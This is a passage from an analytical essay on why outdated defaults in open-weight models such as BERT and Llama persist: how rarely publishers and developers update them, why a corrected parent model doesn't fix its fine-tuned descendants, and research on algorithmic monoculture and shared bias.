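A model counts as maintained here only if people do all four. By that standard, nobody has maintained BERT. Hugging Face's staff noticed its stereotypes about jobs and described them on the model card, but the main weights file stayed the same for almost six years. The DistilBERT sentiment classifier also got a warning about bias on its card, but no corrected weights. The warning may help someone who reads the card before choosing a model, but it doesn't change how programs that already use the weights behave.

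An edited model card or a recent date on a repository is weak evidence that a model is being maintained. The change may be as minor as a bot adding a newer file format, as happened with TextAttack's film-review classifier. A publisher's newer models aren't good evidence either. Google has released many language models since 2018, but those releases didn't change BERT's weights.

An old file doesn't prove neglect, however, because a publisher could check a model every year and find nothing that needs changing. On most of the questions in Saha and colleagues' surveys, opinion hardly moved. But unless publishers record these checks, users can't tell whether a publisher is satisfied with a model or has forgotten about it.

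### Publishers who have moved on

Sixteen of the 50 most downloaded publishers in the October 2025 community article on Hugging Face are individuals. They account for 12.1 per cent of the 50 publishers' downloads, or about 4.4 billion. Only six of the sixteen published a new model in 2025. Jonatas Grosman, the most downloaded individual, is known for fine-tuned speech models and had published nothing new for three years. Emily Alsentzer, whose Bio_ClinicalBERT encodes medical text, last published a model in 2020.

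These figures could mislead, because someone who hasn't published since 2020 may still answer questions and fix errors, and someone who uploads a new model every week may never look at the old ones. The figures are a better guide to how likely anyone is to respond when a user reports a problem. Most of the companies, universities and non-profits in the ranking were still publishing in 2025, though the person who made a particular model may have left.

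Commit histories, which record every change to a repository, are more direct evidence. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, examined more than 380,000 models in November 2023, when the hub was about an eighth of its August 2026 size. The median model had three commits, and 71 per cent of models had fewer than five. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, and the mean was 52.6 days. So the typical uploader seems to have added the files in one sitting and not changed them afterwards.

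Castaño and colleagues also used a fine-tune of DistilBERT to sort 2.76 million commits by purpose. It classed 2.46 per cent as purely corrective and 89.3 per cent as improvements or tidying. These categories are of little use for studying outdated defaults, since one example of a corrective commit fixes a typo, while a new weights file can count as an improvement. The researchers checked 125 commits by hand and found that the classifier had labelled 86 per cent correctly, so its error rate is several times the share of corrective commits.

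Castaño and colleagues divided the models into a more active group, with 16.4 per cent of them, and a less active group with the rest. Their method produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so it doesn't show that 16.4 per cent of models meet any particular standard. The more useful result is that the more active group averaged 11,390 downloads per model, compared with 241 for the other group. If that is still true, publishers put most of their effort into the models that people use most.

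Correcting a few hundred repositories could affect a large share of downloads. Hugging Face reported in 2026 that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. That figure may be a slip, because Longpre and colleagues gave the same percentage for a much larger set, the 2,875 models their annotators covered. But Friedman's snapshot also shows downloads concentrated in a few hundred models. Checking that many for outdated defaults would be manageable, but it would cover only the models people download directly, not their descendants.

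### Llama after Meta's change of plan

Llama is the most important family whose publisher has moved on to a different model. Meta released the first Llama models in February 2023 and Llama 4 in April 2025. It then released no language models for a year, while researchers kept using Llama 3, according to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026). In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, which Digital Today describes as a new model with different architecture and data.

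When the news site VentureBeat asked whether Llama development had ended, a Meta spokesperson said, "Our current Llama models will continue to be available as open source," according to *Muse Spark vs Llama 4*, a blog post by the AI company WaveSpeed. The spokesperson promised that the models would remain available, but not that Meta would correct them. Digital Today reports that the industry expects small updates and maintenance, but this is a forecast, not a commitment by Meta.

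Meta has since returned to open weights, releasing Muse Glimmer in August 2026 (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026) and an open-weight version of Muse Spark in October. Meta would therefore pass any test of whether a publisher is still active, but the new models don't change Llama.

Muse Spark is also not a practical replacement for many Llama users. It has 816 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that running it locally takes two powerful desktop computers. Muse Glimmer is smaller, but anyone who has fine-tuned Llama would still have to repeat the fine-tuning to switch to it.

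### Developers add models but rarely replace them

When a publisher offers a better model, software developers still have to adopt it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often they do, using 4,988 releases of 323 open-source Python projects. For each release, a program listed the places where the code loads a model from Hugging Face. The researchers compared each release with the next to see which models the developers had added, removed or replaced. They left out the period before each project first used a model, which left 310 projects and 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases.

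Developers changed a model in 406 of the pairs, or 14.4 per cent, and changed an ordinary software library in 38.1 per cent. That doesn't necessarily mean that they neglect models. A project usually depends on many more libraries than models, so there is a greater chance that at least one library will change. The types of change differ more clearly:

| Type of change | Share of model changes (%) | Share of library changes (%) |
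|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6 | 37.6 |
| Removal | 8.3 | 23.1 |
| Replacement | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Update to a newer version | – | 38.9 |

Developers usually keep a library current by moving to its next version. The study couldn't detect the equivalent for models, because few publishers number their versions and a new file under the old name leaves the project's code unchanged. It did detect developers replacing one model with another, but only 44 times.

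There is better evidence that developers leave old models alone than that they keep adding new ones. Banyongrakkul and colleagues divided each project's releases into lines of development, such as versions 1 and 2 of a program that developers update in parallel. In 234 of the 451 lines, more than half, no model changed. Only 85 lines ended with more models than they started with, and the median increase among those 85 was a doubling. The method also counts it as an addition when a developer uses an existing model in a second place. The paper's conclusion that projects accumulate models, typically doubling the number they use, is therefore too strong.

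Developers gave reasons for only 328 of the 1,426 model changes. The most common were new features (37 per cent) and a need for better tests (33 per cent). Inconsistent or poor output accounted for four changes. The researchers sorted the reasons into twenty types, none about bias or outdated values, though some developers may have had such concerns without writing them down.

Developers added bert-base-uncased more often than any other model, 86 times in 34 lines of development. Some of these uses wouldn't pass on BERT's assumptions. For example, developers in one project used BERT to split text into word fragments, which requires its vocabulary but not its trained weights. Others added models only to test their code.

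The researchers selected projects with regular and recent releases, so the developers in the sample are probably more attentive than most. Commercial developers could be more or less attentive than these. A bank may review its models every year because a regulator expects it to, while a small company may have nobody left who knows which model its product uses.

### Updates under the same name

Publishers can deliver new weights to people who use a model directly. If Google replaced the weights file in BERT's repository, any program set to load the latest version from the hub would use the new weights the next time it started. Programmers can prevent this by specifying a fixed version, but Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 12 per cent of projects do. Users who had switched off the online check for updates would also keep the old weights.

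Replacing an old model's weights under the same name would be risky because it would change the output of thousands of programs overnight and disrupt the thresholds, stored search indexes and repeated experiments that depend on the old weights. A responsible publisher would probably release the corrected model under a new name, so users would have to switch deliberately.

### When the provider switches a model off

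Companies that run closed models on their own servers can force developers to switch by shutting old models down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications away from retired models and services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim matched 3,933 changes to official retirements that had taken effect by the time of the study and, after adjusting for false matches, estimates that developers made 82 per cent of them after the shutdown date.

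The evidence only partly supports the claim in Kim's summary that these applications had already started failing. Two people checked a sample by hand and judged that 40 per cent of the late changes were repairs to a live product, while 45 per cent were planned changes with no mention of a failure. Some applications may not have been in use at the time. The search also missed developers who never moved, because they left no change to find.

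Longer notice seems to help developers switch in time. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, and developers made 89 per cent of the changes away from its models after the shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and only 13 per cent of the changes were late. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because leaving the service meant rewriting code rather than changing a model's name, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

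Some failures were hard to notice. One application that identified dog breeds from pictures handled the error from the retired model by answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

A forced move removes the old model's defaults even if nobody had noticed them, but it also brings in the new model's defaults, which few developers check. Of the changes Kim studied, 4.5 per cent had a message that mentioned an evaluation or test suite, and 11 per cent added a line of code that tests or evaluates something. Only 8 per cent of developers who named a new model changed provider, and most of the others moved to their old provider's successor model. The successor may be closer to current norms, but the 2026 models in Daryani and colleagues' study still seemed to lag behind the latest surveys.

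People who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company can also lose access to it. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) lists Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B among the models the company planned to retire on 30 May. Another host, Novita AI (2026), gave its customers 15 days' notice to stop using Llama 3 8B before 19 June. It recommended Llama 3.1 8B, which was on Cloudflare's retirement list. That model is only about three months newer than Llama 3 8B, so customers who switched probably got a model with similar values.

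With open weights, though, customers can keep using a model whatever a host decides. A customer who depends on Llama 3, for example, can download the weights and run them elsewhere, which isn't possible with a closed model.

### Why a corrected parent doesn't correct its children

A fine-tuned model's file contains a complete set of weights. If T is the change that the fine-tuner made, then

child = parent + T

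Suppose the publisher later corrects the parent by adding a change C to its weights. The corrected parent is parent + C, but the child's file still holds parent + T, where T is the change made by fine-tuning. The base_model tag on the child's page only names the parent and can't update the child's weights, so someone has to make a new child that includes the correction.

| Descendant | What somebody has to do after the parent is corrected |
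|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Train the corrected parent on the fine-tuning data again |
| Quantization | Convert the corrected parent again |
| Merge | Repeat the merge, ideally with every parent corrected |
| Distilled model | Collect new answers from the corrected teacher and retrain the student |
| Adapter | Nothing, if the publisher has replaced the base under the same name |

A program could repeat a quantization automatically with little compute, but repeating a fine-tune requires its original training data, which the parent model's publisher usually doesn't have and the fine-tuner may have deleted.

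A publisher could try to avoid retraining by releasing C as a separate file that owners of descendants add to their own weights. Ilharco and colleagues used the same arithmetic for task vectors. The review classifier from earlier shows a difficulty with this. Its weight for "wheelchair" is −1.5, and the correction adds 1.5 to make it 0.

| Model | Weight before the patch | Weight after the patch |
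|---|---|---|
| Parent | −1.5 | 0 |
| Child fine-tuned on film reviews | −1.5 | 0 |
| Child fine-tuned on reviews of accessible hotels | 0 | 1.5 |

The patch works for the film-review child model, but the hotel child model had already learned to ignore the word "wheelchair", so the patch makes it treat any mention of a wheelchair as praise. Every owner would therefore have to test the patched model. Real networks would be less predictable than this one because their features share weights.

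Adapters are a partial exception because the base model's weights stay in a separate file, and the adapter's settings refer to that file by name. If the publisher replaces the base under the same name, the next load combines the old adapter with the corrected base, giving parent + C + T. But the fine-tuner trained the adapter on the old weights, so it may perform worse with the new ones or overshoot as the hotel model did. If the corrected base has a new name, the adapter's settings will still point to the old one. Many people also merge an adapter's changes into the base and upload the result as a complete model, which then needs correcting like any other fine-tune.

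In the running example, a correction to bert-base-uncased would reach programs that load BERT by name and accept new versions. It wouldn't reach TextAttack's film-review classifier. That classifier would be one of the easier descendants to remake because its training data are public, but somebody would then have to upload the new weights to its old repository or persuade the makers of the eighteen demonstration apps to switch. The compressed copy belongs to another uploader, who would have to compress the new classifier.

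Unlike descendants of open-weight models, fine-tuned versions of a closed model run on the provider's servers and stop working when the provider retires the model. Developers then have to make new ones, which takes a lot of work. Kim found a median of 693 added lines of code per move for applications with a fine-tuned model, compared with six for applications that only send prompts. The first figure comes from just 62 cases, some of which may be false matches, but the difference is large.

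### BERT and its successor

ModernBERT, released in December 2024, is an example of a replacement published under a new name. Its makers wanted a faster and more accurate encoder for longer texts. They weren't trying to correct BERT's stereotypes, though ModernBERT has the advantage of newer training text.

In the October 2025 ranking on Hugging Face, ModernBERT's publisher, Answer.AI, came 51st. The laboratory in 41st place had about 110 million downloads, or 0.3 per cent of the top 50's total, so Answer.AI had fewer than that across all its models. If all of those downloads had been for ModernBERT, it would have averaged at most 12 or 13 million a month since its release.

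Google had more downloads than the sentence-transformers group, which had about 3.8 billion, and 64 per cent of Google's were for BERT. BERT therefore had at least 2.4 billion downloads, or about 38 million a month since mid-2020. On this estimate, which favours ModernBERT, ModernBERT's monthly downloads over its first nine and a half months were about a third of BERT's average, and the true share could be much smaller. BERT's downloads were still high in June 2026.

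The comparison doesn't show that users would ignore a correction. Developers who were content with BERT's speed and accuracy had little reason to switch to ModernBERT, and a replacement that fixed a well-known fault might spread faster. But it still wouldn't change BERT's existing fine-tunes. ModernBERT, for example, has a different architecture and vocabulary, so its weights can't simply replace those in a model fine-tuned from BERT.

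### Withdrawing a model

A publisher could instead take the old model down. In August 2024 the software company Runway deleted its Hugging Face repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Runway seems to have given no public reason, so it may not have been trying to remove outdated defaults.

Other people uploaded copies, as the model's licence allowed. Longpre and colleagues list two repositories named stable-diffusion-v1-5 among models "created" on the hub between August 2024 and August 2025. Together, the two accounted for 3.5 per cent of downloads. The community article on Hugging Face groups the account that hosts the main copy with Stability AI, another company behind Stable Diffusion. By October 2025, after little more than a year, that account had 20 per cent of the group's all-time downloads.

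The deletion may have led some users to move to a newer image generator, though the figures don't show how many. But the model clearly stayed in circulation. Its history also became harder to follow, because the copies have later creation dates than the original, and descendants that named Runway's repository as their parent now point to a deleted page. Runway also no longer has a page where it could warn users about a fault.

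Datasets have also stayed in use after being withdrawn. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly a thousand papers that cite three datasets of images of people. The creators of two of these datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance. Researchers kept using both, partly through copies and through new datasets that others had made from them. Models trained on the images also remained available.

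The dataset cases are closer to the worry about ageing values than Runway's deletion is, because the creators acted after public objections. They also show that a withdrawal notice has to reach people who use a derived dataset under another name and may not know where the pictures came from. Someone who downloads a fine-tune of a withdrawn model is in the same position, particularly if the fine-tune's model card doesn't name the parent.

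### Notices on the hub

On Hugging Face, a publisher can add an optional new_version entry to a model card, and the hub then shows a link to the newer model on the old model's page. If the newer model also has a successor, the link leads to the latest one. Like the base_model tag, the entry depends on the publisher filling it in, so it is of little use for models whose publishers have left. Users also learn from it only that a newer version exists, not what was wrong with the old one.

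Users can report a problem in the discussion section of a model's page. Castaño and colleagues divided models into two groups by activity. Publishers had closed an average of 0.1 per cent of discussions in the less active group, compared with 17.3 per cent in the more active one. The low figure is probably because many models have no discussions, as well as because some publishers don't reply.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues suggest that hubs publish machine-readable retirement dates, so that developers' tools could warn them before a model changes or disappears. They also recommend that developers keep a list of the models in their software and the purpose of each. Castaño and colleagues propose a "long-term support" label for models whose publishers commit to regular updates. This label would be more informative than a recent edit, especially if the publisher said which defaults it checks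 and how often.

Warnings would work better if they appeared where the model is running. Kim recommends that providers of closed models include retirement notices in their servers' responses, because emails often go to someone who no longer looks after the application. Hugging Face's software normally contacts the hub each time a program loads a model, so it could also print a warning when the publisher has corrected a fault or the parent of a fine-tune has a newer version. A server that works offline would not receive the warning.

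## Whether outdated defaults accumulate

Corrections rarely reach an old model's descendants, so outdated defaults can stay in use for years. People who say these defaults also accumulate could mean that each old model gets further from current norms, that the number of outdated models in use is growing, or that outdated models make a growing share of the decisions people leave to models.

### Three kinds of growth

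Any of the three can happen without the other two. Suppose ten outdated models make 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions that models make in a town each day, and their average distance from local norms is 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for survey answers. The table gives three invented futures.

| What happens | Average gap | Outdated models in use | Share of decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
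| Norms move, and nobody changes any software | 0.15 | 10 | 10 |
| Somebody uploads ten compressed copies, and half the users switch to them | 0.10 | 20 | 10 |
| A big employer moves its screening from a new model to an old one | 0.10 | 10 | 20 |

The gap between a frozen model's defaults and current norms can widen only as far as the norms move. Norms moved little in most of Saha and colleagues' pairs of surveys, and the gap can close again where norms reverse. Gaps are therefore likely to widen on some questions in some countries, but not in general.

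The number of outdated models stored on Hugging Face is almost certainly growing, because people upload many models and delete few. It is less clear whether the number in use is growing, since most repositories have fewer than 200 downloads. Banyongrakkul and colleagues' study of open-source projects is also inconclusive on this question, because developers rarely replaced models but often added no new ones.

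Nobody has measured what share of decisions rely on old models. BERT's monthly downloads have grown, but its share of all downloads has probably fallen. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) recorded 24 million monthly downloads of bert-base-uncased in November 2022. By June 2026 the figure was 41.8 million, 74 per cent higher. Longpre and colleagues found that text encoders, the type of model BERT is, made up 76.8 per cent of downloads before late 2022. A separate count put them at a little over 45 per cent of the leading publishers' all-time downloads by October 2025. The two counts cover different models and treat repeated downloads differently, so they only suggest a decline. Longpre and colleagues also run a public dashboard that shows rankings with and without their one-year filter, which could be used to track old models' share each month.

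Download counts also leave out closed models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites a Mozilla report that puts open models at 20 per cent of usage, measured in tokens. If that is right, old open models can account for only a small part of the text that models process. But counting tokens gives little weight to classifiers. A filter that reads twenty comments of 50 tokens each makes twenty decisions about twenty people, yet it processes only as many tokens as a chatbot generates in one 1,000-token answer.

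### A family with 1,000 uses

How much of an old default is in circulation also depends on how much survives each derivation. For illustration, suppose people use an old root and its descendants 1,000 times a day: 400 times the root, 350 times its children and 250 times its grandchildren. If each derivation keeps a fraction r of the default, then

amount = 400 + 350 × r + 250 × r²

| | r = 0.8 | r = 0.3 |
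|---|---|---|
| From the root | 400 | 400 |
| From the children | 280 | 105 |
| From the grandchildren | 160 | 22.5 |
| Total, in full-strength uses | 840 | about 528 |
| Share of 1,000 uses | 84% | 53% |
| Share after newer models add another 1,000 uses | 42% | 26% |

In the last row, total use has doubled and the newer models have none of the old default. The default's share halves, but its amount stays at 840 or 528. If an old model ranks an applicant's CV too low, the applicant gains nothing when other people start using a new chatbot. The amount would fall only if some of the 1,000 original uses moved to newer models.

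Even at 30 per cent retention, more than half of the default remains, mostly because so many people use the root directly. Retention matters more in families where descendants get most of the use. With 100 uses of the root and 450 in each of two later generations, the default would be present in 748 uses at 80 per cent retention and about 276 at 30 per cent.

A single value of r is a simplification. In the fine-tuning experiments, some defaults survived almost intact and others disappeared, depending on the new data, while an 8-bit copy usually keeps nearly everything. The formula also gives a film review and a job application equal weight.

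### One ancestor and the same mistakes

Common ancestry could make the problem worse than these totals suggest. If ten employers use unrelated screening models, an applicant whom one model underrates can still apply to the other nine employers. If all ten models descend from the same encoder, they may all underrate the same applicant.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied the extreme case, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. "Monoculture" is a farming term, and the danger there is that a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field has the same variety. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest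 remaining applicant on its list.

"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that two firms competing for applicants can each do better by using a shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though they would hire better people if both ranked applicants themselves. This happens at some level of algorithm accuracy, under two fairly mild conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top name on either list is still better on average than the second. Second, a firm gains when its competitor ranks less accurately.

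A small example shows how this works. Three applicants are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each swap of neighbours that separates a ranking from the true order multiplies the ranking's probability by 0.5 if a firm makes it and by 0.46 if the vendor does. (This is the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper. The numbers are invented.)

| | Firms rank separately | Both use the vendor's list |
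|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given list puts the best applicant last | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Chance that neither firm hires the best applicant | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| Average combined value of the two people hired | 4.48 | 4.47 |

The vendor makes fewer mistakes than the firms do, but when it ranks the best applicant last, both firms miss that person. If the firms ranked applicants separately, one could catch the other's mistake. The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the maximum loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

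Two fine-tunes of BERT aren't the same algorithm, however. Bommasani and colleagues tested in 2022 whether systems that merely share components, such as training data or a base model, tend to fail the same people. Their measure is

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If three systems each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject the same 0.1 per cent of applicants. If all three actually wrongly reject the same 1 per cent, H is 10.

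Sharing training data generally raised H in tests on credit and census records. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. The researchers built classifiers, some from OpenAI's CLIP and some from scratch, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The classifiers built from scratch had the most failures in common. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much larger training collection kept its descendants from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

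In both the CLIP tests and similar tests with RoBERTa, classifiers made by training only a new last layer on a frozen base model had more similar failures than fully fine-tuned ones. The RoBERTa tests could compare only men and women as groups, because the tasks had no individuals in common. Still, the results suggest that common ancestry matters most where developers use an old encoder unchanged, as they usually do with all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

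### Models that err alike without a common ancestor

Newer models also make similar mistakes, and descent explains only part of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 open models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random guesses. Models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 percentage points more often, but developers can train the same architecture from scratch, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of shared weights. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies and architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which are made by three rival companies.

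Some of the agreement between models on multiple-choice tests may come from the format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small Llama model. After a correction for guessing, only a marginal pattern remained, which Ali attributes partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

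Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, directly tested whether models share hiring biases. They gave ten recent open-weight models from ten developers a job vacancy and two applicants, and varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

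Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about skills and experience, which employers want. But eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, applicants over 45 faced an exclusion rate of 20.1 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for those under 35. So new training can introduce a bias shared by many models, and replacing old models wouldn't remove it.

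Evidence from real employers is rarer. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position scored the results. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The study supports the general worry about shared components rather than the narrower one about old models, because the models it covered were neither language models nor fine-tuned from one public model.

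In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter also a co-author of the 2021 paper, argue that the exclusion objection fails even if every employer uses the same algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Sharing an algorithm changes which ten miss out, but without knowing the algorithms' biases, one can't say that it puts any particular group at greater risk. They also point out that discrimination is easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in many.

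Their argument is persuasive for jobs, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. A comment filter doesn't have a fixed number of comments to approve, so if every forum's filter treats "gay" as an insult, the filters block more comments without approving others in their place. The point about easy removal also applies less to a family of models than to a single algorithm, because each fine-tune has its own copy of the weights.

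### Old models that select training data for new ones

Outdated defaults could also spread to models that aren't descendants, because developers use existing models to choose, label and write the text that trains new ones.

The dataset FineWeb-Edu is a well-documented case. Its makers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate web pages for educational value, then trained a small encoder on those ratings to score the rest. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), they kept only pages that scored at least 3, which reduced about 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion. So one model's ratings, combined with a cut-off that people chose, excluded roughly nine-tenths of the text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) calls such filters a cornerstone of many prominent datasets and shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score.

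Dataset makers have used CLIP, a model from 2021, to filter pictures for newer image models. CLIP scores how well a caption fits its picture, and they discard the pairs with low scores. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined this method on DataComp, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web. CLIP was more likely to exclude material about LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions, and the filtering widened gaps that the collection already had. This is good evidence that an old model can shape what newer ones learn, but it doesn't show that these exclusions were acceptable in 2021 and became outdated later.

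People can check a labeller's work. For *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o mini label lines of web text, noticed that it sometimes marked "shut up" as toxic, and adjusted some of the labels by hand. They could do this because the fault was visible in the labels, but it is harder to notice a page that a filter has discarded.

People also train newer models on text generated by old ones. In 2025, Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on Alpaca, a dataset whose answers came from an OpenAI model released in November 2022.

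Whether such effects build up depends on whether developers draw each new dataset from the previous one or from the current web. Suppose 10 per cent of web pages about a group use the name it now prefers, and a filter keeps 20 per cent of those pages but 30 per cent of the others. The preferred name then appears in 6.9 per cent of the selected pages. If developers run that selection through the same filter again, the figure falls to 4.7 per cent, and after another round to 3.2 per cent. But if they return to the web, and 30 per cent of pages about the group use the preferred name by then, the filtered figure is 22 per cent. The filter then delays the change but doesn't stop it. For the old usage to become more common, models' own output would have to make up much of the new web text or influence how people write.

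### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied the kind of feedback loop that Weidinger and colleagues had described without measurements. In the paper's account, users become more confident in their beliefs because they take a model's answers as independent confirmation, and the next version of the model then learns from those users.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

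(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But an old checkpoint learns nothing from its users, so its λ₁ is zero and the product can't exceed 1. Lock-in in this mathematical model requires developers to keep retraining the system on what its users say, which nobody does with an abandoned open-weight model. Such a model could contribute only indirectly, by filtering or writing training data for a system that people do update.

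The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small GPT model played people with opinions on four controversial topics and consulted another copy as an authority. Opinions converged near one extreme or the other. But language models instructed to trust an authority may behave quite differently from people.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. On the main measure, the variety of value-laden ideas in users' messages turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer GPT version. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active users, it declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain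 what caused the drops. Variety could also fall because users converge on a new opinion rather than return to older norms.

### The case for keeping old models

Newer models dominate chat and writing, where software puts norms into words. On OpenRouter, for example, Llama dropped out of the ten most used open models within months. If people pick up norms from software mainly by reading what it writes, old encoders have little influence on those norms. But old encoders can still harm people without producing any text, for example when a search engine ranks someone's application too low.

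Another argument is that fixed models make research possible. Because pymetrics's models gave the same output for the same input, Bommasani and colleagues could rerun them to see how applicants would have done at every position. Bone and colleagues used saved checkpoints of the Olmo model to trace its age bias to supervised fine-tuning. Researchers couldn't do such work if developers deleted old weights, but the weights don't have to stay in a live product. This is therefore a reason to archive old models rather than leave them as the default in a programming library.

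Fixed weights also protect users from changes they didn't choose. The Open Source Initiative lists control over one's own systems among the reasons people adopt open models, and applications built on closed models have failed when a provider retired the model. A clinic that has tested a checkpoint on its own records has good reason to refuse an automatic update. But it is usually the operator who decides to keep the old model, and the people it classifies may not know it exists.

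Finally, a mixture of old and new models might preserve some diversity of norms. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants on a model's ranking. Slightly more applicants got no interview when every employer used one of the latest models than when each picked one of twenty models at random. But when each employer could hire only one person, the latest models did best at matching highly rated applicants with jobs. Hedden and Raghavan find that several algorithms can pool more information than one if they are about equally good, but an encoder from 2018 may be worse than newer models.

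None of these results concerns norms, and a mix of older and newer models doesn't necessarily represent a wider range of communities. BERT learned from English books and Wikipedia, and newer models have also learned from plenty of English text. Keeping BERT in use preserves an earlier version of norms that were already well represented, and does little for people who wrote few of those books and articles.
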